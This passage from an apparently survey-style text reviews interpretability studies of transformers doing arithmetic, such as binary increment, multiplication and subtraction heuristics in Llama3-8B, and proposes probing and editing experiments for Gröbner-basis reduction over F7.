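The failed network quickly learned the first two digits and the last, then the third, but never the four between the third and the last. A 12-layer network got stuck in the same way. To test whether the network failed because it lacked the running sum, the researchers added a loss term that trained two second-layer attention heads to predict ĉₖ at each answer digit. The original two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. This extra target works like a hint in neural algorithmic reasoning. The repaired network had a similar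 but not identical mechanism, with one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the difficulty comes from writing numbers in a line. If the products aᵢbⱼ are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This result supports the view that the distance between digits causes the difficulty, but the grid also supplies much of the algorithm in advance.

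### A recovered rule that predicts its own failures

An explanation of a network is more credible if it predicts the network's errors. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add 1 to a binary number. The recursive rule changes a final 0 to 1, or changes a final 1 to 0 and then adds 1 to the remaining digits, so 1011 becomes 1100.

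One network used a different rule. It computed the length of the answer and the position of the last 0, copied everything before that 0, wrote a 1, and filled the remaining places with 0s. Zhang and colleagues inferred this by making changes while the network was writing its answer. When they changed a digit it had already written, it usually continued correctly, but when they changed the signal that marks a digit's position, it started the final 1 and 0s in the wrong place.

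This rule doesn't cover numbers like 111, which contain no 0 and need an extra digit. The network failed on every number of this kind, and in 91% of all its failures the output was one token too short, such as 100 instead of 1000. Only 17 of the numbers up to 131,072, the largest used in training, consist entirely of 1s, so training put little pressure on the network to learn the exception.

When the digits came in reverse order, the network learned to write 0s until it had written a 1, then copy the rest. Zhang and colleagues put a 1 among the 0s, and in 93% of cases the network immediately started copying and got every remaining digit right. At a lower learning rate, the attention head that tracks the final run of digits did not appear, and the network followed the rule less consistently on long numbers.

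The same study shows that a task can look recursive without requiring recursion. In a tree, each node can have a left and a right branch. Networks learned to list a new tree's nodes in preorder, which puts each node before its branches, but failed completely at inorder, which puts each node between its branches. The input already listed the nodes in preorder, so for that task the networks only had to copy the values and skip the brackets.

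### Arithmetic in pretrained language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their mechanisms look less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They identified the most important components by replacing each one's activity with its activity on a different problem. These components alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In Llama3-8B, a probe could read the answer only at the last token, from the middle layers onwards. *All for One* (2025) likewise reports that mental arithmetic happens at the last token, with information the model has moved there from other tokens.

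Within those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. Many respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Each such neuron slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

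The evidence for the individual neurons is good, but the contrast between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is less clear. The networks for modular addition also combine many neurons that each respond to a broad set of answers, and the combination is exact. In a bag of heuristics, a neuron for results from 150 to 159 and another for results ending in 8 would together determine 158. A bag of heuristics is exact if its patterns single out the right answer for every input, and showing this requires testing all the inputs or proving a bound. The study also selected problems that the models got right, so it explains their successes better than their errors.

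In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar division of work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one route estimated the sum while a parallel route found its last digit. The same year, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers with waves and use trigonometry to add them. Nikankin and colleagues regard earlier findings of this type as part of a more complex mechanism, so the two accounts need not conflict.

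More recent papers address how general these mechanisms are. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons work for symbols, words and code. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes an internal number representation shared across operations and input types. Such comparisons can test a mechanism on shifted inputs, which the original studies mostly did not do. The models in Nikankin and colleagues' study are also much weaker than current frontier systems, whose mechanisms may differ.

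### Looking for Buchberger's steps

Neither Kera and colleagues nor Malhou and colleagues looked inside their Gröbner networks for leading terms, S-polynomials or reductions. A related study, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), measured wave patterns in transformers trained on arithmetic and polynomials modulo a prime. A few frequencies dominate after training on addition, while training on multiplication tends to favour either cosines or sines. These measures track the network's progress in training, but they do not identify the steps of an algorithm. Other studies may have looked for such steps.

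A probing experiment could start with the earlier test plan's task of reducing g by f over F₇. The input should list the terms of f in random order, because if the largest term always came first, a probe for the leading term would only have to find the first position. The researcher would train the probe, run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison, and then edit the state the probe finds.

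In the test plan's first example, f = x + 2y² and g = xy + y³, and the remainder is 6y³. A researcher could copy in the internal signal for "the other term leads" from a different problem. If the network uses this signal, it should now answer 4xy, as the total-degree shortcut does. Any other wrong answer would show only that the edit had disrupted the network.

Reducing a polynomial step by step produces an intermediate value that is in neither the problem nor the answer. For example, reducing g = 4x³y³ by f = xy + 4 modulo 7 gives 5x²y², then xy, then 3. If a network follows these steps, changing the 5 to a 6 in its internal state should change its final answer from 3 to 5. A network that replaces every xy with 3 at once would compute 4 × 3³ without forming 5x²y², so it would have no intermediate value to edit.

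For a network that computes whole Gröbner bases, the best value to change is the discarded S-polynomial from the worked example, 6xy² + 3y. Neither substitution nor the closed formula forms this S-polynomial. If the researcher changed it to 6xy² + 4y over F₇, the remainder would be y instead of zero. Adding y to the basis {x + y², y³ + 3} would reduce y³ + 3 to the constant 3, so the whole answer should become {1}.

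The researcher should repeat each edit on many problems, on the shifted test sets and on networks with different starting weights. Failing to find a state would not prove that it is absent, since the network might encode it in a form the probe cannot detect. This is most likely with coefficients. The nonzero elements of F₇ are the powers of 3, so multiplying them amounts to adding exponents modulo 6, which a network could do by rotation. A probe built to find the coefficient 5 as a point on a number line could miss it if the network represents coefficients as points on a circle.
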